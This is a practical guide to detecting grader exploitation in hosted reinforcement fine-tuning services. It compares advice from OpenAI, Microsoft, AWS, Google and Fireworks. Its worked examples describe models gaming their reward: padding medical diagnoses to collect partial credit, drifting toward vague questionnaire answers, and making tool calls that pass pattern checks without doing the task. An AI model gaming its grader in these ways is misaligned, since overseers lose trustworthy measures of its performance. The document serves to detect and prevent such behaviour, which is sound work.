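# Catching grader exploitation in hosted reinforcement fine-tuning: provider guidance and practical checks

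## How hosted reinforcement fine-tuning works and how a grader gets exploited

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) further trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In a hosted service, the provider runs this process, and the customer supplies the prompts, some settings and the scoring rule, which OpenAI and Microsoft call a grader and Amazon calls a reward function.

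Reinforcement fine-tuning suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write an ideal one. But training pushes the model toward whatever the grader scores highly, and the grader only roughly approximates the customer's judgement. If vague or padded answers score well, the model may learn to write them. Learned behaviour that earns high reward without doing the intended task is called grader exploitation, or reward hacking.

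As of December 2026, OpenAI is closing its RFT service. Under the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, remaining customers can no longer start new jobs from January 6, 2027, and o4-mini, the only model OpenAI's RFT guide supports, was scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026. Microsoft plans to keep o4-mini training open to existing Azure customers until at least April 2027. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers RFT on its Bedrock platform for three models, which AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists as Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and the open-weight gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B. OpenAI's documents remain useful because Microsoft's grader specifications are nearly identical to OpenAI's, and AWS requires OpenAI's data format for training Nova.

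### The training loop

The three services run much the same loop.

1. The service takes a batch of prompts from the customer's training file. Each row can also carry reference fields, such as a correct answer, for the grader to use.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt. Each sampled answer is a rollout.
3. The grader scores every rollout.
4. The service adjusts the model's weights to favour the higher-scoring rollouts. Bedrock does this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the answers to one prompt with each other.
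5. Every so many steps, the model answers prompts from a separate validation file, and the same grader scores those answers too. The average is the validation reward.
6. The service saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model as it stood at particular steps.

The loop repeats until the data runs out or the customer stops the job.

Only the grader receives the reference answer. The model learns about the task from a training row only through the reward, so training treats two answers with the same score as equally good. Training also needs the scores to differ. OpenAI tells customers in its guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, that RFT won't help a model that already scores the minimum or maximum on their task.

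In a sample log record from that guide, the mean training reward is 0.42 and the validation reward is 0.68 at step 10 of 20. Judging by the record's token counts, the grader scored about 500 training answers but only 20 validation answers, so changing one validation answer's score from 0 to 1 would raise the validation reward by 0.05. OpenAI also cautions that training reward fluctuates because each batch contains different prompts.

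### What the customer controls and sees

Customers control training mainly through the grader. They also choose the prompts, the validation set and a few settings. The sample job in AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for Amazon Nova models* specifies four answers per prompt, two passes through the data, an evaluation every ten steps, a batch size and a learning rate. OpenAI's customers set fewer of the internal settings, but they can pause, resume or cancel a job. The command list in OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* also includes a command for running a grader on a test answer without training a model.

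Providers mostly report averages: training reward, validation reward, answer or reasoning length, and grader error rates. For a combined grader, OpenAI reports each component separately. Bedrock adds the highest and lowest rewards and a measure of how varied the answers are.

Averages don't show what the model's answers say, so it is important that customers can read the answers themselves. Microsoft links each job to an evaluation that shows prompts, responses and grades at every checkpoint step. OpenAI built a similar link to its Evals product, which it scheduled for shutdown on November 30, 2026. Customers can also use checkpoints to test a partly trained model on new questions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) lists access to intermediate checkpoints as a feature. OpenAI kept only the three checkpoints with the highest validation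 reward, so the suspect grader's scores also determined which checkpoints customers could test.

The provider controls the training system and, for closed models, keeps the weights. OpenAI screened each finished model in 13 safety categories, including harassment, self-harm and illicit advice. A model that had learned to get high scores from a faulty grader by writing useless but harmless text would pass all 13 checks.

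### Types of grader

OpenAI's *Graders* and Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describe the same basic set:

- A string check returns 1 if the answer equals (or, on another setting, contains) a reference text, and 0 if it doesn't.
- A text-similarity grader measures how closely the wording of the answer resembles a reference.
- A code grader runs a function that the customer has written and takes the number it returns.
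- A judging model, which is a second language model, receives the answer along with written scoring instructions and replies with a score.
- A weighted combination, or multigrader, merges several of these scores through a formula.

Amazon's version accepts either custom code or a judging model. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, the reward function receives the conversation and any reference data, then returns one overall score with optional component metrics.

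All of these graders can reward bad answers. An answer that lists every option will pass a "contains" check. Similarity scores give credit for similar spelling, even when the meaning is different. In OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a tutorial on medical questions, a mostly similarity-based grader gave 0.48 to "hypopituitarism" when the reference answer was "pituitary adenoma", a different condition. A judging model can recognise synonyms, but it applies the customer's rubric, which may reward the wrong thing.

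### A worked example: the security questionnaire

OpenAI illustrates RFT with a fictional company, Copernicus, that wants a model to answer questions about its security policy, such as "Do you have a dedicated security team?" The model must return a label (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation based on the policy.

A string check scores the label 0 or 1. A judging model scores the explanation on a scale with five marked levels. Fully correct text gets 1.0 and text with minor omissions 0.75. Partially correct or speculative text gets 0.5, text that is significantly inaccurate or missing important information gets 0.25, and invented policy details get 0. The reward weights the two parts equally:

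reward = 0.5 × label + 0.5 × explanation

| Answer | Label score | Explanation score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, full explanation | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right label, speculative explanation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Right label, vague explanation | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Right label, invented details | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong label, perfect explanation | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The 0.25 for vagueness comes from OpenAI's scoring examples, where "All data is protected with encryption" earns that score on a question about encryption in transit. An answer with this vague explanation and the right label scores higher than one with a perfect explanation and the wrong label. That ranking may be sensible for a company that only needs the labels, but it is a poor one for a company whose clients want to know what the policy says.

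Suppose the model already gets the label right and can write either a specific or a vague explanation. A specific explanation is fully correct with probability p and scores 1; otherwise it includes an invented detail and scores 0. A vague explanation always scores 0.25. The average total reward is 0.5 + 0.5p for the specific style and 0.625 for the vague style, so the vague style scores higher whenever p is below 0.25. If the judging model slightly overrates the vague explanation and gives it 0.5, the break-even point rises to p = 0.5. When the vague style scores higher, each update shifts the model further toward it. Once nearly all the sampled answers are vague, training rarely has a specific, correct answer to reinforce, and the model can remain vague.

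In OpenAI's sample data, the prompt contains only the question. The policy is in the judging model's instructions, which the model in training can't see, so at first that model could only guess at details such as the encryption standard, and p would be low. OpenAI presents the data as illustrative, but if a customer copied the layout, vague answers would score better on average than specific ones. With the policy in the prompt, p should be much higher, and specific answers would probably score better under the same rubric. Whether this grader gets exploited therefore depends partly on how hard the real task is for the model.

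The same setup has two more weaknesses. The judging model's instructions contain neither the original question nor the label, so an explanation isn't penalized for contradicting its own label. Also, four of the six sample rows are labeled "yes" and two "needs review", so a model that ignored the question, always answered "yes" and added a vague sentence worth 0.25 would average about 0.46 on them.

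This arithmetic shows only an incentive, but the OpenAI medical tutorial reports an outcome. The model had to answer with exactly one phrase, and the rubric added up points for an exact match, a clinical synonym, the same disease family and overlapping terms. During training, scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, without any gain in clinical accuracy. The model had learned to pad its answer with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans, which gave it more chances to earn points.

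### Four things that look alike on a chart

A rising reward curve has at least four possible explanations, and the table shows the typical pattern for each. The last column covers an independent held-out evaluation, which measures task success on unseen prompts without using the training grader.

| What is happening | Training reward | Validation reward | Independent held-out evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
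| Real improvement | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Overfitting to the training prompts | Rises | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls |
| Grader exploitation | Rises | Usually rises | Stalls or falls |
| Broken grader | Flat, erratic or rising | Much the same | Unrelated to reward |

Overfitting means the model has learned things that hold only for the training prompts. In the questionnaire, it might memorise a good explanation for the question about SOC 2 certification (a security audit standard) without getting better at questions it hasn't seen. AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* describes the sign as training reward rising while validation reward falls. AWS's *Evaluate your RFT model* calls validation scores below training scores "normal and expected", so a modest gap alone is no cause for alarm.

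A broken grader is a separate problem, because the scores are wrong before the model has learned anything. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a grader that looks for the correct answer in a field named "capital" when the data stores it under "reference_answer". The job then fails silently or scores incorrectly. AWS's *Monitoring RFT training* also treats a high rate of reward-function errors as an implementation problem, separate from overfitting. The reward curve can still look healthy when the grader has a fault of this kind. If the label check in the questionnaire returned 0 for every answer, the reward could still climb from 0.2 to 0.45 as the explanations improved, even though the model would get no training signal for the labels.

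Bad reference data has a similar effect even when the code works. AWS's sample input for reward functions reuses the question about a dedicated security team, with "No" as the reference label on the grounds that an AI has no such team. This is placeholder data, but a customer who trained on a row like that would penalise the model for answering on the company's behalf.

Exploitation is harder to spot than overfitting because validation uses new prompts but the same grader. A gap between training and validation reward can show that a model's gains depend on the particular prompts it trained on. For example, a model that has memorised its training explanations might score 1.0 in training and 0.5 in validation. But if the grader overrates a certain kind of answer, it does so on both sets of prompts, so validation reward alone can't reveal the problem. A model that attaches a vague sentence to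 correct labels, for instance, scores 0.625 on both.

However, if the shortcut depends on a quirk of the training file, such as a label that is far more common there than in the validation file, validation reward will suffer and the two curves will separate. Microsoft tells customers that a significant divergence between the curves suggests reward hacking, while AWS treats falling validation reward as overfitting. AWS's interpretation fits the usual case better. The more dangerous error would be to infer from Microsoft's rule that two curves rising together prove the grader is sound.

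Detecting a shortcut that works everywhere requires a measure that doesn't share the grader's flaw. OpenAI defines grader hacking as high scores from the model grader alongside poor scores from expert human evaluators. For the questionnaire, a security analyst could take questions the model hasn't seen and check whether each answer states the policy correctly and in enough detail to use. Unseen questions aren't enough on their own, because if the training grader scores them, the result is another validation reward. A different judging model with the same rubric would still give the vague sentence its 0.25.

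The medical tutorial shows how easily higher grader scores can be mistaken for better answers. After the padding episode, OpenAI wrote a stricter grader, trained a model with it, and compared the trained model with the original on 100 cases outside the training set. The trained model averaged 0.72 and the original 0.67. The stricter grader produced both scores, so they show that the gain in reward carried over to new cases, but not whether a clinician would find the answers better.

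## What OpenAI and Microsoft tell customers

OpenAI and Microsoft both give much more advice on choosing a task and building a grader than on catching a model that exploits the grader. Some of the advice on choosing a task also helps against exploitation, because following it removes shortcuts before training starts.

### OpenAI's checks before training

OpenAI asks customers to check first whether human experts agree on the task's answers. The experts should work independently, with only the instructions and information the model will have. If their answers differ, the task may be too ambiguous, and the customer should revise it.

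The condition about information matters in OpenAI's security questionnaire, where the model in training never sees the policy. Two analysts who saw only the question "Will our data be encrypted at rest?" would have no basis for agreeing on an answer. So this check, applied as OpenAI words it, would have exposed the layout that lets vague answers score well. It can't expose a bad grader, because the experts never see how the grader would score their answers. A customer could test the grader by running the experts' agreed answers through it and looking for low scores.

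The next step is an eval, OpenAI's word for a repeatable test that scores a model's answers to a set of prompts. The result shows whether the model already succeeds some of the time and still has room to improve. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, a companion to the main guide, says the best candidates for RFT are tasks where experts consistently agree and current models struggle.

A baseline also lets a customer check later whether the answers improved along with the reward. RFT and OpenAI's Evals product use the same set of graders, so a customer can easily make the mistake of scoring the baseline with the training grader. That measures the starting reward, which may not reflect the quality of the starting answers.

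OpenAI also wants the task to be "guess-proof". If lucky guesses earn reward, training reinforces whatever faulty reasoning came before them. A random guess among k equally common labels is right 1/k of the time, or one time in three with the questionnaire's three labels. OpenAI suggests splitting classes into subclasses or replacing multiple choice with open-ended answers. It also tells customers to balance the data or give rare cases more weight, because a model can otherwise learn to guess the most common label. The questionnaire's sample data is unbalanced, with "yes" on four of six rows.

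Making answers hard to guess can give the model other ways to exploit the grader, which OpenAI doesn't mention alongside this advice. An exact match is often too strict for open-ended answers, so the customer turns to a similarity score or a judging model, and the model being trained can exploit those too. In OpenAI's medical tutorial, the model padded its diagnoses on a free-text task where random guessing would have earned very little.

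OpenAI's advice on scoring has the same tension. It recommends smooth scores over pass/fail ones because gradual differences give training more to work with. In remarks reported by InfoQ (2025), OpenAI's Will Hang also preferred continuous rewards to binary ones, and told customers to beware of reward hacking and resolve edge cases in their graders. But smooth scores give credit for partial success, which is the kind of credit the padding earned. In its companion guide, OpenAI follows the advice on smooth scores with a line telling customers to guard against reward hacking, because the model may find a shortcut to high scores without real skill. That line gives no method for preventing this.

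OpenAI gives more concrete advice about judging models. It recommends including examples of great, fair and poor answers in the judge's instructions. It also recommends running several candidate responses, along with correct answers, through the judge to check that its grades are stable and match the customer's preferences. This test is probably the most useful protection in the companion guide, although ordinary candidate responses may not include the odd ones that will emerge during training.

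### OpenAI's 52-word warning

OpenAI treats reward as the main metric to watch during training. The component scores can show whether the model is improving on only one part of a combined grader. Customers can also pause a job to evaluate the current checkpoint on a held-out test set.

OpenAI warns about exploitation later in the guide, in the part on evaluating results. It says that by the end of the job, the validation reward should have given customers a decent idea of the model's performance. It then warns, in two sentences, that the model may have overfitted or learned to "reward hack" the grader, scoring high "without actually being correct", and tells customers to inspect the model's behaviour on representative prompts before deploying it.

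The advice is sound as far as it goes, but a customer would have to decide several things alone:

- **How many prompts to inspect.** If 5% of answers used a shortcut, a reader of 20 answers would miss it more than a third of the time.
- **What "representative" means.** A sample that mirrors the training file may miss shortcuts that matter in production. A sample of typical production questions may miss the rare ones where the policy is silent and invention is tempting.
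- **Who judges the answers, and by what standard.** OpenAI's definition of grader hacking, with human experts as the standard, would settle this, but OpenAI doesn't repeat it here.
- **How to tell overfitting from exploitation.** Overfitting may call for more data or a shorter run, while exploitation calls for a better grader. Inspecting outputs can show that something is wrong without showing which.
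- **What result should block deployment.** OpenAI sets pass thresholds for its own safety screening but none for this check.

OpenAI points customers to the outputs of the final training step, and to earlier steps for comparison. It adds that inspecting outputs can reveal where the grader is too lenient or too harsh. The inspection tests the grader as well as the model only if the reader judges each answer without relying on the grade printed beside it.

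### Microsoft's April 2026 best practices

Microsoft similarly advises customers to define success first, then put disproportionate effort into the grader. It discourages using RFT for style or tone, which OpenAI lists among the objectives RFT can serve.

Before training, customers should measure a baseline on 10 to 100 samples and improve the system prompt as far as they can. Improving the prompt first helps keep them from crediting training with a gain that better instructions would have produced. The sample range is very wide, though. For a pass/fail measure with a true success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points on 10 samples and 10 points on 100. Ten samples are enough to check that the grader runs, but too few to show whether training improved the model by 10 points.

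Microsoft recommends the simplest grader that works, such as a string match when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter. It advises customers to default to deterministic graders, which always give the same answer the same score, and to use judging models for open-ended outputs, partial credit across several qualities, and agent tasks where correctness depends on meaning. It also recommends validating any grader on diverse, real-world inputs, not only on synthetic data.

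Microsoft prefers deterministic graders because they are faster, cheaper and more reproducible, and because gains then reflect changes in the model rather than noise in the grader. But a deterministic grader can be as easy to exploit as a noisy one. Microsoft's example of reward hacking is a tool call with the wrong meaning that still passes a pattern check. A fixed rule may even make a trick easier to learn, since the trick earns the same reward every time. Customers who use a deterministic grader therefore still have to establish that it rewards the right thing.

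Microsoft also advises starting with small datasets and few passes through the data, and changing one variable at a time. For the judging model, it suggests starting with GPT-4.1-nano because it is cheap, moving to GPT-4.1-mini when the rubric is stable, and reserving GPT-4.1 for complex rubrics and production grading. This conflicts somewhat with changing one variable at a time, because each move changes the scoring rule in practice even if the written rubric stays the same. A customer who upgrades the judge should score the untrained model again with the new judge before comparing results.

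The advice on reward hacking comes near the end, among the tips for training agents, so a customer with a simple classification task could easily skip it. Microsoft tells customers to inspect outputs throughout training and names two signs:

- Evaluation scores improve while the visible quality of the outputs gets worse.
- Responses match the grader without performing the intended behaviour, as with the incorrect tool call.

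Both signs are more specific than OpenAI's warning, but neither includes a number, and both require somebody to read the outputs. Visible quality can also mislead, because a fluent answer with an invented policy detail may look better than a plain, correct one. The reader therefore has to check facts as well as polish.

Some of Microsoft's four mitigations address grader exploitation more directly than others. Held-out evaluation sets with diverse real inputs, for example, will catch a flaw in the grader only if something other than that grader scores the model's outputs.

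Giving partial credit for outcome, tool use and safety makes it harder to earn full reward from one trick. But if the three scores are added with equal weights, an agent that uses its tools correctly and safely still earns two-thirds of the reward when it gets the wrong outcome. Microsoft lets customers multiply scores as well as add them, so a customer could multiply the whole reward by the outcome score, and a failed task would earn nothing. This would weaken the training signal on tasks where the model rarely succeeds.

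The third mitigation is to require critical intermediate steps, such as a lookup before a write. This seems the most useful of the four for agents, because it lets the grader check part of the intended behaviour. An agent might still perform the lookup and ignore the result, so the grader should also check that the written value matches the one the agent found. The fourth mitigation, deterministic grading, removes noise but has the limits already described.

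### What Microsoft's skill files add

Microsoft also publishes fine-tuning advice as a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that an AI coding agent can load when a user asks for help. One version, in SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, calls reward hacking the number one way that RFT fails. According to its main instructions, reward hacking is "guaranteed" if the training and evaluation graders differ, and the symptom is a gap above 0.10 between training and validation scores. Its index links to a separate reward-hacking file on aligning graders, monitoring and iteration.

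The evidence for the rule is one experiment. Microsoft trained with a code grader that checked the structure of program text, and evaluated with a judging model. The two graders' scores differed by at least 0.24. Microsoft's fix is to use the same grading logic for training and evaluation.

"Guaranteed" is too strong. Two different graders can rank answers in the same order, in which case training on one also improves scores on the other. A gap between graders can also exist before training. If the untrained model scores 0.70 with the code grader and 0.46 with the judge, the gap is already 0.24. If it instead starts at 0.50 and 0.45 and finishes at 0.80 and 0.56, the gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.24, and most of the gain in reward didn't carry over to the judge. That growth would be a reason to suspect exploitation. The final gap alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, and the skill gives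 no starting scores for the experiment.

The proposed fix is riskier than the threshold because using the training grader for evaluation removes the gap between graders even if the model is still exploiting the grader. The advice makes sense if it means training on the evaluation grader when that grader better reflects what the customer wants. But the customer then needs another measure, not used in training, to check whether the model has begun to exploit the improved grader.

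The skill is more convincing on setting the difficulty. It tells customers to run the untrained model through the grader and aim for a failure rate of 30 to 50%; the version in Microsoft's azure-skills collection uses 25 to 50%. A pass rate above 90% means the task is too easy. Some arithmetic supports these numbers. Suppose training compares four answers to each prompt, and each answer passes independently with probability p. The chance that all four receive the same score, leaving nothing to compare, is

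p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴

At a pass rate of p = 0.5, the model would learn nothing from 12.5% of the prompts. That share rises to 32% at p = 0.75 and 66% at p = 0.9.

A failure rate in the target range is weak evidence that the grader is right, however, because the grader may be failing the wrong answers. Microsoft notes that a 100% pass rate from the first rollout can come from an easy task or from a lenient or broken grader, such as a word-overlap score that passes anything close. Customers should also recalibrate the pass threshold, the score at which an answer counts as a success, whenever they change the dataset.

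### Where the services stand in December 2026

OpenAI announced its wind-down in stages. The table combines its original schedule with the status on OpenAI's deprecations page in mid-November 2026.

| What is ending at OpenAI | Scheduled date | Status in mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for organizations that had never used it | May 7, 2026 | Closed |
| Fine-tuning for organizations that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days | July 2, 2026 | Closed |
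| o4-mini, including fine-tuned versions | October 23, 2026 | Absent from the list of upcoming shutdowns |
| Evals | Read-only October 31, closing November 30, 2026 | Read-only |
| New fine-tuning jobs for remaining customers | January 6, 2027 | Open |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the judge in the questionnaire example | January 14, 2027 | Running |

The November list omits o4-mini, which is consistent with a shutdown on schedule, but OpenAI doesn't say there that the shutdown happened. If it did, RFT at OpenAI effectively ended in October, because o4-mini was the only model its guide supported. The January deadline would then matter only for other kinds of fine-tuning. Evals had become read-only and was still due to close on November 30.

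Azure's RFT offering has lasted longer than OpenAI's. In mid-2026, Microsoft listed two models for RFT: o4-mini, which was generally available, and GPT-5, which was invitation-only. Microsoft set October 16, 2026 as the retirement date for the base o4-mini. It retires fine-tuned models separately, ending training first and deployment later, so o4-mini training on Azure can continue after the base model retires. Azure also supports fine-tuned models after their base model retires, a policy that Voutila (2026) traces to 2025 in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. An Azure customer who begins to suspect exploitation months after training may therefore still be able to test the model, while an OpenAI customer with a fine-tuned o4-mini probably can't.

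Microsoft's *Outcome-driven learning systems* (2026) also promotes a different route, in which customers write their own training loop for an open model and Microsoft runs the hardware. Customers build an environment, which is a practice version of a business process with its own tools and data, and a rubric scores what the agent does there. The system keeps changes that score better on held-out tasks. This is a good rule against overfitting, but Microsoft also tells customers that "an environment already contains its eval" and describes the two as a single artifact. If the same rubric scores both practice and held-out tasks, the held-out score is another validation reward.

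Grader exploitation can occur without any change to the model's weights. Microsoft recommends improving the agent's prompt, tools and written procedures before training, and gives an example in which this raises a support agent's rubric score from 0.60 to 0.92. Because the optimizer used that same rubric as its target, the rise might reflect real improvement, a better fit to the rubric's quirks, or some of each. The same doubt would apply to any gain a customer gets by following the April advice and tuning the system prompt against the training grader for a week.

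### What customers can still use without OpenAI's tools

Customers can follow most of OpenAI's advice with any provider. They can have experts compare answers in a spreadsheet, make a task's answers harder to guess, balance the labels, or read a sample of outputs. They can also run the independent held-out evaluation, provided they own the questions and the scoring.

The automatic record of answers and grades at each validation step disappears with Evals. OpenAI points customers to a guide for moving to Promptfoo, another evaluation tool. A new tool can rerun old prompts only on a model that is still available, so once o4-mini is retired, the answers that customers saved are the remaining evidence. On Azure, the linked evaluations still provide this kind of record. Microsoft also offers one command that checks whether a grader's configuration is valid and another that scores sample outputs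 with the grader. Only the scoring command can help detect exploitation, because a valid configuration can still reward bad answers.

Customers who keep their own record should save the grader's exact version and each component score along with the answers. They should also plan for the retirement of judging models. After January 14, 2027, customers who used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a judge won't be able to reproduce that judge's scores through OpenAI's standard service. Comparing its scores with those from a replacement would mix the change in the trained model with the change in the judge. It is safer to save answers from before and after training and have the new judge score both sets.

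## What Amazon, Google and other services tell customers, and where the advice conflicts

AWS publishes more about grader exploitation than OpenAI or Microsoft does, but the advice is spread across guides and blog posts for three products. Bedrock handles most of the training itself, SageMaker trains agents that act over several turns, and Nova Forge lets subscribers run the grader and the agent's environment on their own systems. The Bedrock guide has nothing about reward hacking. Customers get detailed Nova Forge documentation only after they subscribe, according to AWS's *Reinforcement Learning*.

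### Amazon's checks before training

In its Bedrock and Nova guides, AWS tells customers to start with 100 to 200 examples, confirm that the reward function works, and then scale up gradually. It also asks for at least 100 evaluation examples.

A small run is a cheap way to find a broken grader but a weaker test for exploitation, because the model has little time to find a shortcut. AWS's best-practices post *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock* recommends a batch size of 128 for most uses and says small datasets often keep improving for 6 to 12 passes. With 200 examples, that comes to about 9 to 19 rounds of sampling. AWS's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* reports that most failures in the team's own runs became identifiable within roughly 30 training steps. Those runs trained agents on longer tasks, so the comparison is rough, but exploitation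 could still appear in a long run even if the pilot showed none.

AWS gives two thresholds for the baseline score. If the untrained model consistently scores 0%, the customer should first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. If it scores above 95%, RFT may be unnecessary. Both rules depend on the grader being right. AWS's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026) describes a coding grader that gave every answer the same correctness score, which AWS attributes to test code that never ran the model's program. A customer who saw 0% from such a grader and followed the rule would start collecting example answers, which wouldn't fix the bug in the grader.

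To rule this out quickly, the Bedrock post suggests running an answer that matches the reference through the grader and confirming that it gets the maximum score. That test can't explain a baseline above 95%, because a lenient grader also gives correct answers full marks. To detect leniency, the customer needs to test wrong answers too. AWS recommends testing the grader on "known outputs" but doesn't say that some of them should be wrong.

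AWS gives more exact advice about using models as judges. It tells customers to measure how often the judge agrees with human raters, and to require that it agree with them at least as often as they agree with each other. For example, if two security analysts agree on 85% of explanations, the judge should agree with them on at least 85%.

A high average agreement rate can still hide the kind of error that training exploits. Suppose the judge agrees with the analysts on every answer except vague ones, which it always overrates. If 10% of the sample is vague, the judge passes with 90% agreement. Training then makes vague answers more common, and once they make up half of the output, agreement falls to 50%. Customers should therefore check what the disagreements have in common and repeat the comparison on answers from a partly trained model.

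### Evaluation first, reward second

AWS's most useful advice against exploitation, given in the SageMaker post, is to build the training environment first, then an external evaluation, and only then the reward. The evaluation can be a short program that runs a model on a fixed set of test tasks and returns a success rate. The customer runs it on both the untrained model and a strong reference model. If the untrained model scores zero, AWS says to stop and simplify the task.

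The order makes sense because a customer who writes the reward first will be tempted to reuse its code, including any mistakes, in the evaluation.

AWS also distinguishes between testing whether a model generalizes to new tasks and checking its results independently of the reward, a distinction OpenAI and Microsoft leave unclear. AWS cautions that SageMaker's managed evaluation job does only the first, because it scores new tasks with the customer's own reward function. If that function accepts answers in the wrong format, the evaluation will not reveal it. AWS recommends scoring the same rollouts again with a separate, stricter program.

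Two other recommendations in that post fit badly with this one. The first is to use the same scoring rule for training and evaluation by default. In AWS's example, SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures, the rule is an exact match with a labeled answer, which leaves little room for error about what counts as success. Implementing the rule a second time in separate code will catch bugs in the training version. But if the rule is a rubric for a judging model, AWS's default has the same drawback as the similar advice in Microsoft's skill files.

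The second is in AWS's troubleshooting table, which attributes rising training reward with flat validation reward to reward hacking. Like the diverging curves in Microsoft's rule, this pattern usually fits overfitting better than exploitation.

### Warning signs and length penalties

The Bedrock and Nova guides list three worrying patterns: reward that levels off below 0.15, reward that varies more and more, and falling validation reward. All three are signs that training is going badly as measured by the grader. Exploiting the grader usually produces high reward that varies less as the answers converge on the same trick, so a successful exploit would show none of these patterns.

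According to the Bedrock post, a sign of reward hacking is that training reward climbs while human ratings stall or fall. Bedrock reports the reward, but the customer has to organize the human ratings. When this happens, AWS advises reading the model's answers, revising the reward to cover everything the customer cares about, and adding strict length penalties if needed.

SageMaker makes it easier to read what an agent did. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026) says customers can inspect the agent's steps, rewards and traces in MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments.

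A length penalty suits a model that pads its answers, as the one in OpenAI's medical tutorial did, but it can backfire when useless answers are short. In the security questionnaire, a vague sentence is shorter than a specific explanation, so a penalty on every word would encourage vague answers. AWS had a similar problem in the Nova Forge project, where a reward for shorter conversations helped push the model into guessing immediately. In the SageMaker post, AWS warns that penalizing turns teaches an agent to answer before it has the information it needs. It is safer to penalize only length beyond what good answers use, which a customer can estimate from the reference answers.

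### What Google offers

Google offers RFT with customer-written rewards. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists one supported model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, available through a beta version of the API. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, customers can score answers with a string match, a Python function, a judging model (an "autorater") or their own web service, and can combine several rewards.

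Neither Google's overview nor its quickstart warns about exploitation. The overview comes closest, saying that creative tasks need a well-designed reward function, possibly with human feedback or expert evaluation. Google Cloud's *Quickstart* shows customers how to supply a validation file, run an evaluation every five steps, and find charts of training reward, evaluation reward and answer length. It doesn't describe what a worrying pattern on those charts looks like, and refers readers to a separate metrics page for help interpreting them. When the job succeeds, Google deploys the last checkpoint. The quickstart then sends the finished model a sample request, "Why is the sky blue?", which would reveal little about a grader for security questionnaires.

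Before training with Google's graders, it is worth checking how they extract and match answers. In one example in Google's grader specification, the reference answer is "Yes" and the grader accepts any text containing it, so "Yes and no" and "Yesterday" would both pass. For a stricter check, Google lets customers extract the text between two answer tags, keeping only the last tagged answer, and then require an exact match.

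Google also limits rewards from Python functions and string matches to the range from −1 to 1. If a customer's function returned scores from 1 to 10, every answer would receive 1, leaving no differences in reward for the model to learn from. The limit can also cancel out one part of a reward. If a function gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for good formatting, a correct, well-formatted answer would score 1.2, which Google would cut to 1, the same reward as for a correct but poorly formatted answer. A customer who tested the function locally wouldn't see this unless the test applied the same limit.

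Google's service has two features that could help. According to the overview, an evaluation service can run automatically during tuning, and it could serve as an independent check if the customer gave it different criteria from the reward. Customers can also start a new RFT job from a checkpoint of an old one, so someone who found an exploit could correct the grader and resume from a checkpoint saved before the model learned the exploit.

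### Fireworks and other hosts

Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, gives the most practical instructions on reading outputs. Its dashboard shows the prompt, the full answer and the score for each rollout. Fireworks tells customers to look within the first 15 to 30 minutes, then to inspect 5 to 10 random rollouts every few epochs (passes through the data). It advises them to check that high-scoring answers are actually good and low-scoring ones bad. It also tells them to check midway through training that the model isn't gaming the grader, which Fireworks calls an evaluator.

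Reading ten rollouts will reveal a common trick, but has about a 60% chance of missing one that appears in 5% of answers. The schedule also conflicts with Fireworks's advice to save money by starting with a single epoch and adding more only if needed. A customer who stopped after one epoch would never reach the check due "every few epochs" and would have to rely on the early check and a final one.

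Fireworks lists reward hacking as a possible cause when reward rises, then crashes and stays low. But an exploit earns high reward by definition, so a crash fits Fireworks's other suggested causes better, such as a learning rate that is too high. Another symptom on its list, the same response to every prompt, is a better sign of reward hacking. If that response scores well on every prompt, the grader is probably at fault. Fireworks's suggested fixes include sampling more varied answers, but that alone would not fix the grader.

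If a customer suspects an exploit, Fireworks recommends stopping the job, going back to the last good checkpoint, reviewing recent rollouts, improving the evaluator and restarting with a lower learning rate. The customer has to read the checkpoints' answers to decide which was the last good one, because the rewards came from the suspect evaluator. Changing the learning rate and the evaluator together makes it hard to tell which change solved the problem.

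Other practitioners put more weight on the work before training. In *How to Train Your Agent*, a talk for OpenPipe about an email assistant, Corbitt says the two hardest problems in reinforcement learning today are realistic environments and reward functions. He also stresses starting with prompted models. AI Engineer, in its account of a talk on RFT for agents, also puts better prompts, simpler tasks and better tools ahead of training. This matches Microsoft's advice to improve the prompt first and carries the same risk if the grader is faulty.

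The table compares the five services. Google's column covers its overview, quickstart and grader specification, and Fireworks's covers its monitoring guide.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Amazon | Google | Fireworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with bad responses | Try several candidate answers on the judge | Try diverse real inputs; bad answers not specified | Try known outputs; bad answers not specified | No advice | Try known good and bad outputs |
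| Baseline | Some success, with room to improve | 10 to 100 samples | Reconsider RFT at 0% or above 95% | No advice | No advice |
| Independent evaluation | Held-out test set; separate scoring not required | Held-out real inputs; separate scoring not required | Build it before the reward (SageMaker) | Optional evaluation service | Held-out reward only |
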